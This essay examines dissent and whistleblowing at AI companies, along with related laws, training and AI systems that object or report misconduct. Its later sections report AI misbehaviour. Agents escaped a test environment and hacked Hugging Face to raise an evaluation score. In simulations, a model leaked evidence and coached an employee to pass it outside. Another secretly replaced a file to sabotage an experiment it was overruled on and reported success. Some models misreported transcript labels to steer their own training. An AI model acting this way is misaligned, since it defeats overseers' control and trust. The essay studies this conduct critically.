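In February 2026 several more departures became public within days. OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed the planned release of erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called this "absolutely false". An OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's advertising plans, which she thought could lead to manipulation of users. OpenAI also dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader said its research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew (2026). At Anthropic, the head of Safeguards Research, Mrinank Sharma, resigned with a public letter. 10News reports that he found it hard to ensure that principles really guided actions.

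Of these cases, Beiermeister's is the most like that of the engineer with the shortened safety test, because she opposed a particular release. It is also hard for an outsider to interpret, because an employer can have a genuine reason to dismiss someone who has objected, or can use an unrelated complaint to get rid of them.

Soon afterwards, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on the use of their AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* adds that both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused. The signatories were therefore dissenting from something their own employers were considering.

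The largest letter came that summer, after a security incident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then gave two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, six days to investigate.

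A week later, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, they reasoned that no company can slow down alone without losing ground, so each needs a way to verify that the others have slowed too. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 a few days later.

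These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that AI companies still have people who object. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also issued a statement supporting the idea, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Employees take little risk when they sign a letter their boss has signed. The letter proposed new tools and did not accuse any company of wrongdoing, so it was closer to promotive voice (suggesting improvements) than to a warning. On a team where almost everyone had signed, refusing may have taken more independence than signing.

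The military letter is therefore better evidence that open dissent was common. The pacing letter still shows that employees had become more willing to speak publicly about risk. No current OpenAI employee put their name to the "Right to Warn" in 2024, whereas three former colleagues counted 394 who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. The two letters asked for different things, and OpenAI had many more employees by 2026, but a company full of people afraid of controversy would probably not have produced 394 signatures.

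### A resignation at Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

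SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) says that Coxon belonged to the pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. He had not worked in a safety role, so his case suggests that counting only safety staff would miss some potential objectors.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Another, the researcher Evan Hubinger, responded to Coxon's claim that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within the next ten years. So after Coxon left, Anthropic still had employees who held such views and expressed them while working there.

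Coxon's warning had more visible consequences than most. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that within a week the chief executives of leading AI companies had also called for a slowdown, which drew more attention to the risks. Anthropic said that month that it would let outside evaluators verify its safety practices, though this may not have been a response to Coxon.

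Coxon warned about the direction of the whole industry but did not reveal a particular failure. Voters and politicians can act on that kind of warning, but it gives an inspector nothing specific to check, such as a log or a model's name. Companies have both legitimate and self-interested reasons to keep such details secret.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The table combines that letter with the posts quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls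 at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied how to monitor models' written reasoning; technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Tested models for misalignment; took part in the Hugging Face investigation; worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets | He shared no secrets, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
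| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the accident within minutes |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and said OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. Their letter says they acted within the company's working norms, and that the way OpenAI dismissed them had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

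OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

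Those recommendations were to keep external auditors in the company, preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and let safety researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. OpenAI says it accepts all of them, so the public disagreement is mainly about what the three people did and what the rules allowed.

OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected them of leaking model designs. It also mentions the earlier arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which would have made any company more nervous about leaks. The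 three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also deny leaking to The Information, which had reported on a new model that was harder to monitor, and argue that the article damaged their work.

People use disappearing messages to protect sensitive conversations from hackers as well as to hide misconduct, so their use alone doesn't show which was intended. Once the messages are gone, neither side can easily prove what they contained.

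The main factual question is how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear. The three say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was working out its policies as it went along. Both could be partly right, since a ban on sharing confidential information may be clear in general but leave a technical contact unsure what an outside investigator may see. The written rules from that period, and evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who dealt with METR, would help show whether the three broke the rules and whether the company applied them evenly. Even if the three did break the rules, their outspokenness could still have played a part.

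Outside observers have drawn different conclusions. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion article, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. It also points out that OpenAI disclosed some of its agents' attacks only after others had discovered them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) presents OpenAI as trying to separate approved from unapproved sharing while the industry slowly gives evaluators access. A company can sensibly want both openness and control over who shares what, but if it approves all of the sharing itself, evaluators may never hear about the problems it would prefer to hide.

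Many people have described the three as whistleblowers, but they defend themselves by saying they were doing their jobs. They don't claim to have reported wrongdoing to an outside body against the company's wishes. Under Near and Miceli's broad definition, someone who helps an outside investigator can still be a whistleblower if they disclose illegitimate practices. That doesn't mean the law would protect them, and Nolan quotes a policy specialist who thinks it probably would not.

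### Questions from Congress and an earlier warning

On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions. The members asked what the three had shared and with whom, whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether Altman would promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November. Apparently, by early December OpenAI had not replied publicly and the three had not sued. California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI at about the time of the dismissals, and the Los Angeles Times reported in November that the state had sued the company. That case concerns the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's safeguards.

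The lawmakers' letter also describes an earlier episode that may matter more for oversight than the dismissals. It says, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that slower testing would delay the models' release. If this account is accurate, people objected and their managers overruled them, as in the Challenger case.

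On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said its new monitoring system, when run on records of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. This suggests better monitoring could have prevented it. But the test was easier than detecting an attack in real time, because the system's builders already knew what kind of attack had been missed.

### Has selection removed the objectors?

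Every dismissal or resignation removes someone who has objected, so selection is clearly taking place, but its size is harder to judge. The three people dismissed equal less than 1% of the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the pacing letter. If their dismissal made the others 5% less willing to object, the effect would be like losing about 20 more. The deterrent effect on those who stay could therefore easily exceed the selection effect.

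Most of the evidence that the dismissals changed how staff behave comes from the three themselves, who no longer work at OpenAI and have an interest in the answer. Forlini reports continuing controversy among the staff, so at least some people were still arguing. Yet a dismissal can frighten colleagues even if it was justified. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with evaluators are safe, and the cautious ones may stop having them.

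The number of people who leave also understates the loss when objectors hold unusual positions. Korbak and Balesni had inside knowledge of the Hugging Face investigation. A successor may be equally willing to challenge a manager but will not remember what the investigators asked for or what they received. Dissolving a team can have a similar effect, because it removes jobs that gave people a reason to look for problems. Both are closer to witness effects than to a change in the kind of people a company employs.

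Hiring can offset departures. After the wave of departures in 2024, OpenAI hired all three of the researchers it later dismissed. Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A company determined to avoid criticism is unlikely to have hired them. Some objectors also move to rival companies or start their own, as the founders of Anthropic did after leaving OpenAI. The new company may gain the critics the old one lost, but they can no longer see what their former employer is doing.

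AI researchers are better protected than most employees because their scarce skills make them hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. It says leading researchers could earn $5 million or more a year. The essay also gives examples of employees opposing military contracts and asking the US financial regulator to investigate their own company.

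This is unreliable for several reasons. High pay also gives researchers more to lose by annoying the company. Companies most need the people who make models more capable, and these may not be the people who test the models for danger. The Brookings essay accepts that a single employee probably can't stop a release, because executives control the budgets. AI may also make researchers less scarce as it takes over more of their work.

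Employees do not always use their power to support safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Kokotajlo told Fortune that three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats in the process. The staff's threat to leave was probably the most effective collective action by employees at any AI company, and it left the board with fewer people inclined to challenge the chief executive.

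Nothing reported so far ties any of these departures to AI-mediated work or to anyone's agreeableness. The disputes were about confidentiality, publication, particular products and the pace of development, and they could have happened at a company whose employees never used AI. Nobody has published personality scores for those who left. Balesni says he kept his managers informed, and Wang says she promptly reported her own mistake. That sounds more like conscientiousness than a taste for conflict, but people defending themselves against dismissal would naturally emphasise such things.

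### Why public cases can mislead

Public cases are a poor sample of all the objections at AI companies, because people rarely resign or go public when a company handles their concern well, for instance by agreeing to extend a safety test. Suppose 100 employees each raise a concern and the company treats 95 of them well. If four of the other five go public, and only one of the 95 does, then 80% of the public cases will involve bad treatment, even though the company treated only 5% of the employees badly.

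The opposite error is just as possible, because an employee who saw Korbak leave the building and decided not to email METR will not appear in any newspaper. If AI employees behave like the Australian whistleblowers, at least nine report only internally for every one who reports externally, not counting those who say nothing.

These cases are also an unreliable guide to trends over time. OpenAI's old non-disparagement terms would have kept some earlier disputes out of the news, so part of the apparent increase in dissent since 2024 may reflect greater freedom to talk about it. Journalists also pay more attention to AI companies than they once did, and a researcher with a large following on X can reach the public without press coverage.

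Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. OpenAI accounts for most of the well-known cases. It may treat objectors worse than its rivals do, or it may employ more people willing to object. The three dismissed researchers praised its past culture of open disagreement. A company with no public cases might have excellent internal channels, or employees too frightened to use any. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with an anonymous survey. As in the Australian survey, they would ask all staff whether they had seen a serious problem, whom they had told and what happened next. They would also need to reach people who had left.

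## Remedies: legal protection, reporting channels, training and AI systems that object

Most remedies try to make people more willing to speak up, so they address behavioural effects. A ban on retaliation also partly counters selection, because it makes it harder for companies to get rid of people who report. These remedies don't help when nobody saw what happened. The main proposals for addressing such witness effects are to place outside inspectors in AI companies and to have AI systems report the misconduct they come across.

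### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. In an example from *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a company's routine safety test shows that users can trick its new model into carrying out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company is under pressure from competitors, so it adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, misstates the test results in public and ignores the danger. An employee then reports the real results in confidence to a government agency. As the law stood in mid-2025, it was doubtful whether the company had done anything illegal, and therefore whether the employee would have had any remedy if fired.

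California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee of a company that trains the most powerful models can now report a violation of the act itself. For large developers, violations include making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and failing to follow their own published safety framework. "Covered employees", a smaller group responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a danger that breaks no law. But the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also take a particular form, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful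 human oversight.

The employee in the example could not rely on SB 53 for protection when reporting the danger itself, because the damage is too small and a human directs the attack. The law might protect the employee for reporting the company's false statements, if they concern catastrophic risks or the company's framework. If the company had told the truth and released the model anyway, SB 53 would probably not protect the employee.

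SB 53 also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models for dangerous behaviour. Early drafts included them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. Nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read "covered employee". LawAI thinks it probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but it might not include someone like Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining. The statute, as published by FindLaw, lists who may receive reports: the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. The list omits outside evaluators such as METR, so the section would not obviously protect conversations like those that preceded OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals.

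The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses a lower threshold. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security even if no one had broken a law, so it would probably cover the cyberattack example. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the same standard has protected federal employees for decades. Employees could not waive the new rights by contract. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay. However, the bill covers only reports to the government or within the company, and Bullock and Arnold expect it would not protect people who warn of highly speculative harms.

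A bipartisan group of senators introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 it was still in committee, and two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, was still campaigning for the bill in mid-October. Even groups that want strict regulation have had other priorities. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation said whistleblower protections deserved attention but left them out of its minimum demands (ARI, 2026).

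The EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and relatives. LawAI considers the protection of relatives important because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. The directive covers dangers only if they involve a breach of EU law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. An engineer employed in California could probably not rely on the directive, though.

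| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US proposal) | EU directive, applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, but only "covered" ones for dangers that break no law | Employees; the defence-bill version adds contractors | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff, relatives |
| A danger that breaks no law | Only if the risk is "catastrophic" | If "substantial and specific" | Not as such, but developers of the most capable models must reduce systemic risks |
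| Permitted recipients | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Government, people in the company | Authorities, the company and, under certain conditions, the public |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not law as of October 2026 | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 |

The engineer with the shortened safety test is a harder case than the cyberattack example. If the company published the document that lists the test as complete, and the test concerned catastrophic risks, the engineer could report a misleading statement under SB 53. If the document was internal and the company had not committed to a two-week test in a published framework, there may be no violation. The federal bill might not help either, because the engineer knows only that nobody has shown the model to be safe, not that it is dangerous. The engineers who asked for images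 of the shuttle Columbia's wing were in the same position.

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting employees who report that their company has broken its public commitments. An engineer could then compare what the company promised with what it did, without having to prove a danger. This would give companies a reason to promise less, so it would work best alongside a legal duty to publish a testing plan.

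New York law already protects workers, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the danger threatens only one person. In September 2026, the state's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

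### Whether protection and rewards work

There is better evidence for paying people who report than for protecting them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. In health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Money may not explain the whole difference, because health care differs in other ways and staff there may find fraud easier to document.

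A laboratory experiment supports the same conclusion. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that financial rewards made people more likely to report law-breaking, without much weakening their other motives. The possibility of being judged by others increased reporting when the public was more aware of the harm and reduced it when the public was less aware. This could discourage the engineer from reporting, because outsiders can't see what harm a missing ten days of testing might do.

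Rewards would have to be large to matter at an AI company. Bullock and Arnold report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million. Daniel Kokotajlo risked shares worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, so an average award would have more than covered the loss. But such programmes usually pay a share of the penalties, so someone who reported a danger that breaks no law would probably get nothing. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers rewards.

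Legal protection seems to do less to motivate people to report. In the Australian survey, it was the least important reason for reporting, and more people stayed silent because they thought reporting was futile than because they were afraid. A ban on retaliation does not make reporting any less futile. However, AI employees may have more to lose than Australian civil servants, and a survey of people's reasons cannot show how they would have behaved without legal protection.

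A protection also helps only if employees can enforce it. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That would matter in disputed dismissals like Ryan Beiermeister's. Judges deciding whether to grant a temporary order must also consider the chilling effect on the employee's colleagues. The state's fine for retaliation is a less serious threat to companies than a lawsuit for damages. LawAI notes that the fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company at the act's $500 million minimum for a large developer.

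Aviation shows how delay can undermine a good law. Airline and aircraft workers have had federal protection since 2000, and can refuse work that they reasonably believe breaks safety rules. Yet when the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett complained of retaliation, the investigation took nearly four years, according to Wilson, Gibson and colleagues. Another three years passed before his deposition, and he died before the deposition was over. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues recommend letting whistleblowers go to a federal court if the Labor Department has not decided within 180 days, though that is still a long time at an AI company that releases a new model every few months.

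Legal protection alone would also be unlikely to make up for missing witnesses. In the earlier model, cutting the number of witnesses from 50 to 10, each with a 2% chance of reporting, lowered the chance of at least one report from 64% to 18%. If the law doubled each person's chance of reporting to 4%, the chance of at least one report from the ten remaining witnesses would rise only to 34%. Each would need a nearly 10% chance of reporting to bring it back to 64%.

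It may therefore be easier to add witnesses than to make the existing ones several times more willing to report. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act that would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. These evaluators would not depend on the company for their pay or promotion. But most of the measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and an evaluator who sees only their own tests would still miss a test that was shortened elsewhere.

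### Company channels

Internal channels matter more than external ones for everyday oversight, because most people who report do so internally first. OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. According to Transformer, the policy is quite general and gives few details about how employees are protected. Reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the problem led to a lawsuit. An employee might reasonably doubt that the legal team is the right place to report a problem, even if every lawyer on it behaved well.

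Transformer reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its whistleblowing policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, had campaigned since that summer for companies to publish their policies, and then to publish figures on how staff use them and what happens to their reports. OpenAI had not committed to publishing such figures. One unnamed company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

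Outcome figures would be more useful than policies because employees could see from them whether reporting achieves anything. A rise in reports after a policy change may be good news, so the figures would need careful interpretation. The most informative data would probably be how often the company confirmed a concern, what it changed in response, and how many people who reported were still employed there a year later.

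SB 53 now requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with directors and senior officers every quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer, that person does not receive it. The monthly update addresses the silence of employees who expect nothing to come of speaking up, because they learn whether anyone is acting on what they said. The quarterly report makes an objection more likely to succeed, because a team lead can no longer dismiss it without the directors hearing of it. Before the Challenger launch, the officials who gave the final approval never learned that engineers had opposed it.

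LawAI points out that employees need only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but need reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports a sincere but weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if their identity leaks and they face retaliation. Companies could fix this by promising in their own policies not to punish any good-faith report.

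Companies have real reasons for wanting limits. An employee with a grievance could give valuable technical secrets to a competitor and call it whistleblowing. Executives also fear that their companies would become unmanageable. The larger ones employ thousands of people, many with strong and conflicting views about AI, and no company could reopen every decision that someone thinks reckless. A manager may also have to dismiss someone for reasons unrelated to a concern they recently raised.

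The objection about secrets is strongest against disclosures to the press and weakest against confidential reports to a regulator. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues note that US trade secret law already lets people give secrets in confidence to government officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. They add that a finding of danger need not be a trade secret. The engineer could say that a test stopped on day four without revealing how the model works. As for manageability, a duty to record and answer a concern leaves the decision with the manager and takes much less time than giving every employee a veto.

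Some retaliation is too subtle for any policy to prevent. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, one AI employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A manager can leave somebody out of an interesting project without writing anything down, and the person will struggle to prove why.

### Training people to speak and to listen

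Airlines began training crews to speak up after accidents in which a junior pilot or flight engineer had noticed the problem but failed to get the captain to act. This training, called crew resource management, addresses a behavioural effect by teaching junior crew to state a concern clearly and repeat it, and captains to invite concerns and answer them.

*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 accounts of such training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour as intended, but the review could not establish whether flying became safer. Serious accidents are so rare that a single airline could train its crews for years and still not have enough data to tell.

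The training method makes a large difference. In *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness* (1996), Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker compared ways of teaching people to speak up in a team. Several methods improved attitudes to assertiveness, but people needed practice and feedback before they behaved more assertively. An AI company that only shows its staff a video about speaking up may therefore get better survey results without getting people to speak up more in meetings.

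Even practice may not make people speak up more. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised experiment with 71 experienced anaesthetists in Boston. Half attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, then took part in a simulated operation in which a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthetist each gave them something to challenge. The other half did the simulation first. Video recordings showed no significant difference in how often the two groups spoke up. Participants said that uncertainty about whether there was really a problem was one thing that held them back. A short course in assertiveness does little to remove that uncertainty.

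The best evidence of an effect on safety comes from a larger programme in US veterans' hospitals. It trained surgical teams to challenge each other about risks and to use checklists in briefings before and after operations. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) found that deaths after surgery fell by 18% a year in 74 hospitals that had joined the programme and by 7% in 34 that had not yet joined. The hospitals did not join at random, and the checklists may have saved lives even where staff did not challenge each other. But a briefing gives everyone an expected time to speak, so a nurse can raise a worry without having to interrupt a surgeon during an operation.

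A company could easily copy that structure by holding a meeting before each release at which every evaluator states how long their test ran, how long it was supposed to run and whether they would sign off. The engineer would then be answering a routine question rather than accusing the lead. This should help agreeable people most, if they hold back to avoid open conflict. It would not help with tests that AI agents ran without an evaluator watching.

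### AI systems that argue

An AI system can raise objections that people avoid raising for fear of blame. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave groups an AI recommendation and a chatbot that argued against either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. When the chatbot argued against the recommendation, there were signs that groups became better at judging when to rely on the AI. People did not generally find the task much more work. A chatbot like this might reduce automation bias in teams that review AI output together.

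In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member, and had an AI system present counterarguments during some of the discussions. In those discussions, participants found the atmosphere more flexible and were more satisfied with the process and the result, especially the members in the minority. The groups were small and the results mostly describe how participants felt, so the experiment does not show that a junior employee would contradict a real boss more often.

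Nemeth's work on authentic dissent suggests caution about assigning an AI system to object, because people may treat its objections as an exercise. A system told to object to every release will also object whether the release was tested for two weeks or four days, so a manager learns nothing from the fact that it objected, though its arguments might still be good. The system would be more useful if it had access to the logs and objected only when they contradicted the release document.

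Many workplaces already have AI systems that give warnings only in certain situations, such as when a machine is about to fail or someone is breaking a safety rule. Qi, Yan and Ren (2026), in *From doubt to trust*, surveyed 385 employees in two waves about such warnings. People whose AI systems warned them more were more willing to work with AI (a correlation of 0.39). They also rated AI as more capable and more benevolent, and these links were stronger among people who valued its recommendations. This suggests that warnings need not make an AI system unpopular, so companies may have less reason to avoid building systems that give them.

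The survey provides little evidence on whether warnings work. Qi and colleagues did not measure whether anyone followed a warning, had fewer accidents or became more willing to object themselves, and employees who like AI may rate everything about it more highly. A warning about an overheating machine also rarely contradicts the boss. Employees might feel differently about a system that reported their manager to the directors for cutting a test short.

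### AI systems that report misconduct

The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* goes further, proposing that AI systems already doing research or monitoring inside AI companies use dedicated channels to report misconduct they come across. This remedy is the one aimed most directly at witness effects, because an AI agent that ran a safety test and wrote the summary may hold the only record, apart from the log, of when the test stopped.

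The essay includes draft instructions for such a system. The system should first consider how likely and how serious the misconduct is, whether it lacks context that only a human would have, and whether it can investigate without alerting the wrongdoer. For the shortened test, it would look for a record that someone with authority had approved the change. If it found one, and the release document disclosed the change, it would not file a report. Otherwise it would send the evidence to a reviewer, without telling the lead if the lead was under suspicion.

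False reports are the most predictable difficulty. If $m$ is the share of work that involves misconduct, $h$ the share of misconduct that the system reports, and $f$ the share of innocent work that it reports, then the proportion of its reports that are genuine is

$$\frac{mh}{mh + (1-m)f}$$

Suppose AI agents examine 100,000 pieces of work a month, of which ten involve misconduct. If they report 80% of the misconduct and only 0.1% of the innocent work, they will file eight genuine reports and about 100 false ones, so about 7% of the reports will be genuine. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to 44%. These numbers are invented, but misconduct is rare enough that even a very accurate system could accuse more innocent people than guilty ones. Reviewers might then stop reading the reports carefully.

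People could also manipulate the system. *AIs as Whistleblowers* warns that someone could plant evidence to damage a colleague's career, or that the company itself could quietly sabotage the reporting channel. Hiding an investigation from a suspect requires giving the AI system a private workspace and perhaps private reasoning, which a misaligned system could use for its own purposes. The essay proposes letting the company's monitors see both. That reduces the risk, but a suspect who runs the monitoring could still discover the investigation.

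There is some evidence of how current systems behave when nobody has given them such a channel. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's research blog, describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant in a fictional Anthropic safety team. Claude found evidence that the company was about to overstate how well a new model resisted attempts to get round its safeguards. It raised this with the people responsible and then with the company's leadership, who told it that they had reviewed the matter and were confident in the result. Claude accepted the decision. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) found from the transcripts that the leader was a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

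After the fictional release, an important employee resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared drive. The agent tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. The agent then turned to a junior employee who was worried about the result and afraid of losing her job. It gave her evidence, described ways to get it to outsiders and helped her word a question, which she posted in a channel shared with other companies. It also told her several times that she did not have to do anything. Lynch and colleagues think the internal escalation was reasonable and the later steps were not.

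The fictional company really was misleading people, and a human who did what the agent did might deserve praise. But the agent saw only part of the evidence and could not check whether it had misunderstood the test. Nobody had told it to leak or to coach anyone. Aengus Lynch, who led the research, asked the Bureau, "who is accountable for what Claude just did?" A person who leaks documents can answer for it in court, but here the junior employee would have borne the consequences of the agent's judgment.

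Researchers built and revised this scenario in search of bad behaviour, so it does not show how often such behaviour would occur in real offices. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can set up these scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic has an incentive to present AI as dangerous. Even in this scenario, direct leaks were uncommon. In tests of 13 models from several companies, with 20 runs each, models sent confidential information outside without permission in nine of 260 runs. The researchers could not reliably count how often models coached a person to do so.

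Other simulations in the same post suggest that today's models are unreliable objectors, sometimes helping with apparent wrongdoing and sometimes acting on their objections without permission. In one, a company founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment to himself from investors. Models created or changed records in ways that could conceal evidence against him in 119 of 260 runs, while in a few other runs a model contacted the victims from his laptop without permission. In another, a Google model objected twice to an experiment and lost permission to post further objections. It then secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, and reported success. If overruled AI systems behave like this, their human supervisors lose control of the work and can no longer tell that anyone disagreed.

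The risk extends to AI systems that judge the behaviour of others. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When told that an accurate label would train such refusals away, several Claude models gave the wrong label most of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 86% of cases, compared with 17% when the consequences were reversed. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the figures are not a fair way to rank companies. But they show that an AI reporter may misreport facts to get a result it favours, so a reviewer would need to check its claims against the original logs.

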